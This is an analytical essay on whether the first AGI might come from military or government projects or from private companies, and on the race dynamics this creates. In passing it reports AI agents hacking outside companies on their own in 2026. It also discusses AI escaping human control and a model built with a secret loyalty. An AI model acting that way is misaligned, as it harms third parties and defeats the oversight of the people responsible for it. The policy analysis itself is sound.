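# Military research as a route to the first advanced AI, and the race it creates

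## What is being asked, and who the players are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Armed forces also want it, and they have money, contracts to award, legal powers and some laboratories of their own. Could the first AGI come out of military work, and would it matter if it did?

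People have tied AGI to war for about as long as they have used the term. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races, gave an early definition of AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. His main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products and copies of themselves. He expected the American military to sponsor much of the research on it, but thought that without a compelling threat, like the one behind the atomic bomb project, sceptics would prevail and research would grow only as fast as the industry it created. AI has so far grown through industry, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) described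 the development of powerful AI as a private-sector business with very little government oversight.

Gubrud pointed out that people have always limited what armies can do, because they tire, make mistakes, and resist "being herded into senseless wars". An army with a general replacement for the human brain would no longer be limited in this way. This worry applies to any army that gets hold of AGI, but who builds it also matters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that an AGI project under the US government would alarm other nations, because they would see it as a weapons programme. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that a government project without enough caution and security could be worse for national security than the status quo.

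*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows whether or when AGI will become feasible, and that talk of an "AGI arms race" meanwhile justifies aggressive investment and lets private firms shape the rules that bind them. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed. The warning about motives is fair, but the question of a race still matters because governments can act on a belief in AGI whether or not the belief is right. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of its actual state.

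### The terms

A system would count as AGI if, for example, it could take over the work of a capable tax lawyer and also that of a capable supply officer, without a separate product for each. Definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose testing for this with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both definitions on the grounds that human cognition is not truly general and that "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as moving about. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides generality into levels, with mastery of several task domains at a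 lower level and the full range of human cognitive tasks at the top. The RAND and Pennsylvania editors let each contributor choose a definition, and found that most described a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general scope, with a degree of autonomy.

The choice of definition affects who could get there first. A company with a large data centre could pass the test in *A Definition of AGI* without building a machine that moves. Gubrud's standard includes running a factory and flying an aircraft, so an armed force would probably have more to contribute.

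Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, such as a system that designs better chips than any engineering firm and plans better military campaigns than any general staff. Writers don't always distinguish it from AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Marine Corps University's site, uses both terms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain.

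Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A model that summarises court filings for a law firm, for example, can also summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence officer. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but it needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector verifying limits on military AI would have to pry into a state's economic and military secrets.

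A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could disable every other country's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. James Fearon, who also wrote for the collection, doubts that AGI could do this reliably against a well-prepared opponent, because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and the defender could respond with decoys, randomisation and systems cut off from any network. Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology, also found such a large lead implausible, but he argued that rivals would fear it anyway and that this fear was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

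That fear feeds the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself threaten others, who respond in kind. If Washington builds AGI only to guard against a Chinese surprise, Beijing still faces an American AGI. This can happen even if the two governments are not on bad terms, since Gubrud sees the potential for confrontation wherever separate armed forces are within reach of each other. The severity depends on how much a state gains by taking the lead, and Gubrud calls an arms race unstable when surging ahead can bring a significant advantage. A state gains little by surging if its rivals will match any extra effort and small differences in position barely change the balance of power.

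### Four forms of the military route

On a military route, a defence body builds, funds, directs or takes over the project that first produces AGI. This can happen in four ways, which differ mainly in who employs the researchers and who can give them orders.

A government can build AGI in its own laboratory. The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. It is run by the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories also design the country's nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the mission joins the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one research system. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the department would use the system to generate scientific foundation models, which are large general-purpose models for research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the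 Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. But the mission's stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, a more modest goal than AGI, and the Energy Department is not an armed service.

A defence ministry can also pay for research at universities and contractors. The ministry picks the topics, the researchers stay at their institutions, and a breakthrough might begin with a grant for a better learning algorithm. Gubrud foresaw this form for nanotechnology. But the Pentagon's current priorities lean towards application. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Six Tech Area Leaders* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six. The AI entry is now "applied artificial intelligence", and the official in charge of it oversees the use of data, analytics and AI across military operations.

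A national project would absorb the private firms. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines the extreme case, a single project under direct government control, and notes that the government could get much the same result without literally nationalising the companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also allows for weaker government involvement that may grow over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that nationalisation or a fully state-run project is very unlikely, because of the cost, the legal challenges and the US government's decades of little interest in such things. It proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and willing companies.

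That kind of partnership leaves the companies intact. In a looser version, a private developer keeps its owners and staff but adapts its models to suit its defence customer. The Pentagon could make a large contract depend on whether a model will help with tasks such as choosing targets, and the developer might train its next model accordingly. The Pentagon is already a customer. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* reports that a Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, gives service members access to commercial models. This form is the hardest to recognise from outside, because the first AGI would carry a company's name and the contract terms that shaped it might stay secret.

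### Military use and frontier development

Public discussion often treats two different activities as one. Military use means applying AI to the work of armed forces, such as finding targets, flying drones and keeping units supplied. Frontier development means training the most capable general models of the day. A defence ministry can spend heavily on military use without ever training a frontier model.

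The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, the Maven Smart System, is software for headquarters rather than frontier research. The system, which Palantir built, brings intelligence together for commanders and helps them follow and direct a battle. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that its use across the military surged during the year. The War Data Platform, a central hub for the department's data, is even further from frontier research. In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on it that covers data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk. The Pentagon's budget request for autonomy and AI also covers much more than AI. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* put the fiscal 2026 request at $13.4 billion, which spans aerial,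 ground, maritime and underwater vehicles and includes only $200 million specifically for AI and automation.

Michael has been open that the frontier lies in private industry. Defense News' *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (2025) reports that he told reporters in August 2025 he wanted to use "latent capability that's primarily been invested in by the private industry". He put that investment at $300 billion a year and asked, as a buyer would, how his department could draw on it.

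The two activities are connected, because a better general model makes for better military software. If Vaynman and Volpe are right that the civilian and military versions are often identical, a company that trains a model for office work has also trained one for staff officers. So a drone programme or a targeting system is good evidence that armed forces want advanced AI and have reasons to put pressure on the people who make it, but poor evidence that they are building AGI themselves.

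### The players

The leading American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google with its DeepMind laboratory, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. All are companies, and none is part of a defence ministry.

"The Pentagon" is shorthand for the US Department of Defense. In September 2025 Trump signed an order that made "Department of War" a secondary title for official correspondence and ceremony (ExecutiveGov, *Trump's Executive Order Renames DOD to Department of War*). Formally changing the department's name would take an act of Congress, so both names are in use.

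The Pentagon office that matters most here began in late 2021 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a merger of several units including the Maven programme. It has reported to Michael since August 2025. Cameron Stanley, who earlier led Project Maven and then worked on national security at Amazon Web Services, has headed it since January 2026. The office supports Maven and the War Data Platform and developed GenAI.mil. It brings AI into the armed forces, but depends on the companies for the general models on GenAI.mil.

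China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to make civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces, and vice versa. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much say this gives the PLA over a developer such as DeepSeek than how the Pentagon deals with its suppliers.

### The American government's "super intelligence"

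On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* quotes Stanley's announcement that the military had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would now use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure superiority in every domain. In AI research, superintelligence means machines far beyond human ability, but the new name doesn't show that the Pentagon has such machines or expects them soon.

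The new name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The administration presented an accord with AI companies the same day, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, so the new term includes even spam filters.

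The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Until Congress or the president adopts one, the old definition applies, and existing statutes and contracts keep their wording. In October the Marine Corps told its personnel that SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use have not changed. The Pentagon promised that programmes and partnerships would not be interrupted.

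Accounts of the motive differ. According to the order, today's systems have outgrown the old name. Hindustan Times describes an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image, and Trump has complained that "artificial" makes it sound unreal. Some experts find the new term "more aspirational than accurate", as Terrill (2026) puts it in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Vincent states that the new name does not mark a technological milestone. The Super Intelligence Force's name can also mislead, since it is a task force that coordinates federal AI work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

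### Where the views part

Some people expect a national project to take over, and others expect companies to stay ahead. They disagree about what defence money can buy and how far a government can control a private laboratory. Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making firms cut corners on safety, while Sarah Kreps worries more about a long, murky approach to AGI and thinks a faster, more open race could be steadier. People also disagree about China's intentions, which affect whether rivals would sabotage a project before it finished. Nearly everyone cites the Manhattan Project, but they draw different lessons from it.

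## Whether a national project or a private company gets there first

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known forecast of a government takeover. It appears in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the next decade of AI. He expects the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a descriptive claim, about what will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He also thinks it should happen, and spends most of the chapter arguing for that. A takeover could be likely and still be a bad idea, so the two claims need separate evidence.

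### From visible progress to a takeover

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts with shocking jumps by 2025 or 2026, when AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, companies would train models on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents would start to take over software engineering and other desk jobs. With each jump, more scientists, executives and officials would come to believe that AGI was close.

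In Aschenbrenner's scenario, an AI model would then frighten people, perhaps by helping novices make biological weapons or by hacking critical systems on its own. He also thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories will be a major part of what triggers the government's response. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn sombre, and officials would ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading laboratories would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

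He allows that the military might employ the researchers but doesn't think it has to. He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. Because several arrangements would count, the forecast is easier to fulfil and harder to check. The Pentagon already has contracts with AI companies, so another one wouldn't show that the forecast had come true. A merger of the laboratories or a move to a secure site would be much better evidence.

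Aschenbrenner relies heavily on two precedents. In early March 2020 hardly anyone in authority took covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also began slowly, with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. So a government that seems inactive this year may still act next year. That is true, but it means that inaction now fits his theory as well as action does, and the theory can be tested only by whether the government acts by his predicted dates.

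*Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes an earlier version of this mechanism from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects, presumably because so few people expected superintelligence soon. He thought the major agencies would probably start to monitor the people doing the research if prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was just around the corner. On this account, a shift in scientific opinion would be enough to prompt monitoring, without a disaster. But scientists could take a long time to agree, and a government can't take over a project it hasn't noticed.

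*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Marine Corps University's site, also describes a government takeover. It opens with a fictional history in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. Some companies sue to prevent a takeover, but the Supreme Court sides with the government, which uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI's systems in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to resist less.

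### Why the government should take charge, on this view

Aschenbrenner's first reason is theft. Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He thinks that no private company could keep its weights safe from an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. Researchers would need strict vetting, constant monitoring and secure rooms to work in, and the data centres would need physical defences. He believes that only a government can supply these, and that security alone almost settles the matter. If he is right that companies can't prevent theft, a company's lead and its caution would both count for little, because a rival could steal the model and use it carelessly.

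He also doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first. An executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and an unvetted employee might misuse it without anyone noticing. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the laboratories' special governance structures, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

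Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares part of this worry, although she thinks nuclear analogies mislead AI policymakers. She compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person can make a decision that harms millions. But this comparison also counts against a national project, which could give the president sole authority over AGI as well. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

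The third reason is safety. Suppose tests of a new system give ambiguous results, and its developers want to delay the next training run by three months to investigate. A company with competitors close behind would find it hard to wait that long, while a single project with a long lead could use some of that lead to investigate. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for choices like this, which might come up every week.

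This is the weakest part of his case. In his own version of the example, news arrives during the delay that China has stolen the project's weights and is racing ahead, so the government feels the same pressure to hurry that the companies did. He also admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent. He makes a decent argument that start-ups are badly placed to handle superintelligence, but this doesn't show that a government is well placed to.

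Aschenbrenner expects military uses to stay with the government and civilian ones to return to the companies once the danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He also wants allied democracies to join the national project, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects.

### Manhattan, Apollo and the Army

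Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" as the first of its key recommendations. The report defines AGI as systems that at least match humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

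The Commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the money for them. It also recommended that Congress tell the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, many about trade, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each commissioner felt about AGI.

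Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about losing control of AGI, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He also wanted the country to assume that China could surprise it at any time, without waiting for intelligence agencies to report a Chinese lead. This is prudent up to a point, but it gives the country no obvious point at which to slow down, because even a report that China was behind would not justify doing so.

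Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo also relied on contracts with industry. But Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI and the bomb "polar opposites", because the government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Both points are correct, since the government can contract with a company either to carry out the government's plan or to continue the company's own. The Commission's recommendation is compatible with either kind of contract.

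In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the need for a huge national programme but want to model it on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their account, each project cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion in today's terms. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology found many uses.

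They give several reasons to prefer the second. Secret military work would make the public distrust AI, just as the association with bombs made people distrust nuclear power. It would also concentrate power and could start a contest to build power plants and data centres, which China is very good at. Following the scholar Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country gains most from a technology by spreading it through the economy, and they reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that brings victory by existing. Their programme would therefore pay for AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. Most of this doesn't require the government to build the first AGI.

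A third version gives the Army a role. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Major General Jake Kwon, an Army strategist, and the scholar Benjamin Jensen point out that the Army built and guarded the places where the scientists worked during the Second World War. It could do the same for data centres by providing land on its bases, speeding up contracts and calling up Reserve and National Guard engineers for short periods. Teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists would help companies keep spies out.

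Kwon and Jensen would leave the models to industry. They think that AI rests on mathematics and designs that are already widely known, and that improvements come from data, chips, scale and adaptation to particular uses, which calls for a large network of firms more than a secluded group of scientists. Aschenbrenner believes the core researchers will hold valuable secrets, so he would move them to a secure site. Kwon and Jensen's plan is named after the Manhattan Project and was co-written by a serving general, but it gives the state much less control than Aschenbrenner's does.

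### AI as an input to other products

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, answered Aschenbrenner a month after the essay came out. He granted that spending on AI would grow a hundredfold, that this would be enough to reach AGI, and that armed forces would come to depend on it, but he denied that a government takeover follows from any of this.

Electricity is his main counterexample to Aschenbrenner's argument. It spread quickly, it made the countries that had it far stronger than those that didn't, and every tank and missile relies on it. By that argument it should have led to a Manhattan Project, but private companies developed it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives, computers and the internet have similar histories. Governments buy all of these, but often they aren't the largest customer.

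Tabarrok argues that governments can keep a military secret by guarding only the last few steps of production. A hostile country with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers, so the American government doesn't need to control power stations. Similarly, a navy could use a commercial AI model to plan submarine patrols and keep secret only the submarine information it enters, which armed forces already know how to protect. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to other technologies because governments oversee an unusually large share of their supply chain.

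How much this helps depends on what an AI model can do before anyone adapts it. Tabarrok cites Aschenbrenner himself, who wrote that models are "hobbled" until engineers give them tools and background information, and that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in a software engineering test by itself but 14% to 23% inside Devin, a product built around it. If the added parts matter that much, AI is like electricity and the state can concentrate on its own additions. If AGI is more like an army that follows any order it receives, Tabarrok accepts that governments will fight to control it.

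Supporters of the national project can reasonably reply to the electricity comparison that AI, unlike electricity, has a single hard step whose product an enemy could steal. A company may spend $100 billion to train a model whose weights a thief can copy, while the tools around the model have been fairly cheap to build. A state that wants to keep AGI from China would then have to guard the model itself and perhaps the researchers who know how to train it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's point that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical also supports a national project, because the secret last steps would then add less.

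But this answer supports strict security more than government ownership. A state could send guards and counterintelligence officers to a private data centre, as Kwon and Jensen propose, and let the company continue its research. Governments may also not grasp what AGI can do until they see it working, and by then several companies might have the chips and know-how to build it. Seizing the first company would then give the government a lead of about a year before the others caught up.

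The US government has so far behaved more as Tabarrok expected. Emil Michael plans to draw on private investment, and GenAI.mil offers commercial models. When the Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to protect American AI from criminals and foreign states, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

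This preference comes from politics as well as procurement. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), notes that the bomb project was a model of state-run science, which the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose. The main figures in the bomb project were scientists, soldiers and officials, while those in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. A president with other views could decide differently about the same companies.

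### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner and Tabarrok mostly argue about what governments will do. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether merging the West's AGI projects would be a good idea. They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

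A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other. But regulation might also slow them down if they stayed separate, and competition has some benefits for safety. It gives companies reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. So the benefit of merging them could be smaller than it seems.

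The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips in one project should speed up that project, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work matters most. But China might pool its own chips in response, and might do so faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wants a lead partly so that the project can stop and check its systems.

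Hadshar and Davidson agree with him that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and thieves might attack it sooner. If it grew large enough, it could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. They suspect that a merger would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger reason to steal. They also see no reason why the government couldn't protect several companies, or order them to protect themselves, though they say they aren't security experts.

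Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would be closer to the president. Somebody could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while really serving one person. Aschenbrenner, who fears a coup by a chief executive, would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Hadshar and Davidson fear a coup by whoever controls the merged project. They doubt that such checks would hold once the project had enormous power, because the people in charge could drop the checks more easily than they could get rid of rival companies.

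Their guess depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and doubts that regulation can calm competing companies, could use the same analysis to favour a merger. They would also change their minds if securing several companies proved impossible, or if China had too few chips to respond.

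Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a merger is not inevitable. The rising cost of training AGI will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Two projects that split the market equally can both cover their costs if the market's total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If training costs $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, for example, two projects could survive but three could not. A government's interest in AGI doesn't have to lead to a merger either, because the government can use defence contracts and partnerships instead.

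Some designs fall between the two extremes. A single project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and then let many companies adapt and sell the model. This would keep that first stage under guard, as Aschenbrenner wants, and leave the products in private hands, as Tabarrok expects. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

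Some proposals would involve more than one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that because the first AGI project might become a kind of world government, a project led by several democratic governments is more desirable than a private one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out how such a project might work. Bostrom has since described a private alternative, an "AGI Corp" in which foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Even rival powers could invest, which would give them a reason to want the company to succeed.

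### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology have held up well. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Some of the most striking claims still need checking, but his forecast that AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving looks about right. The frightening demonstration he predicted also came roughly on time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies on their own, an event now known as the Hugging Face incident. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down.

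The July attack also counts somewhat against Tabarrok. The agents did real damage without any secret military additions, so a model that can do this is closer to a weapon than electricity is.

Washington has also become gloomier, but without the result Aschenbrenner expected. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which is what a Manhattan Project would build. In 2024, two years earlier than Aschenbrenner expected, the Commission raised the question of whether to have such a project.

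In October 2026 Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a step that looks like the start of a national project. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares the appointment to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to give the atomic bomb project to the military, because it places AI within national security and, for now, leaves Congress out. The appointment also fits Bostrom's expectation that intelligence agencies would start to take notice of AI, which Carrigan in 2023 thought was exaggerated.

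But the Force's work so far is closer to regulation. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that it has told the laboratories to report incidents. On 3 December administration officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other signatories of the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These discussions about auditors suggest that the government is not about to absorb the companies.

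The Genesis Mission is the state programme with the strongest claim to be called a Manhattan Project. The Commission wanted Congress to pay the companies, but Townhall reports that several leading developers have promised the mission $2.4 billion worth of computing power.

The loudest demand for nationalisation in late 2026 came from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the AI companies because he considers them dangerous and objects to their growing role in the security state. Aschenbrenner also wants a takeover, but one that would bring the companies and the security state much closer together. A president who took Ackerman's advice might fulfil Aschenbrenner's forecast of a takeover and then do the opposite of what Aschenbrenner hoped.

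So far, those who expect a private company to get there first have predicted the government's role more accurately. Tabarrok predicted that governments would be important customers and would build their own AI tools without controlling the industry, and Hadshar and Davidson said that governments could get involved through contracts and partnerships. Both descriptions fit the situation in December 2026. But these forecasts were easier to make because they mostly assumed that things would continue as before, and the period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government takeover, late 2026 to 2028, has only just begun.

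The type of scare may matter more than the dates. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese theft would probably help to trigger the government takeover, because theft is a reason to put researchers and data centres under guard. The scare of 2026 came from an American company's own agents, and the government could respond with incident reports and auditors. Those measures would look inadequate if China were caught with a leading laboratory's weights, so such a theft would test his forecast much better.

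## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first because he thinks that whoever has it will dominate everyone who doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a government has good reason not to race if it believes that superintelligence would be decisive and that someone will build it soon. They don't claim that either belief is true.

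1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which has to include the power to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and know that superintelligence would be decisive.
3. A state that races therefore threatens its rivals' survival, and they may go to war to stop it.
4. Racing also makes the state more likely to lose control of its superintelligence, and a system that can defeat every army would then threaten the country that built it.
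5. Even if the state keeps control, the few people who command the system could overpower their own country's institutions.
6. So each state would rather that nobody raced, and it will hold back as long as it trusts the others to hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might strengthen a country gradually as its firms adopted it, and rivals could keep up. Only a sudden leap would leave rivals helpless. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying generally ahead of China in technology, which they don't oppose.

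Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to get AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

### War before anyone finishes

Katzke and Futerman think China might attack American data centres or chip factories if it learned that the United States was a year away from a system that could disable Chinese missiles. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that Washington wouldn't answer with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

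Proponents of this view see three ways a racing state might avoid an attack by its rivals, and none looks good to them. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the state has nobody to race against. The state might keep the project secret, but a project this size needs huge buildings and a great deal of power, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the research, the state gets no lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

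This argument assumes that governments would risk a war over a machine that doesn't exist yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that racing is a mistake but have doubts about this assumption. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were clearly improving itself quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

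Their triple risk consists of being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. They also describe ways a war could start without a deliberate strike against an AI project. Inspectors can count missiles but not AI capability, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger and both go to war expecting to win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. A race would encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches, and would raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. All this could happen even if no government believed in superintelligence. That makes the risk of war harder to dismiss, although ordinary military AI could cause much of the same trouble without a race to superintelligence.

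In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps also blames uncertainty for wars, but her remedy is to move faster. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because nobody knows how close the others are to building it. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for such mistakes. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to both economies.

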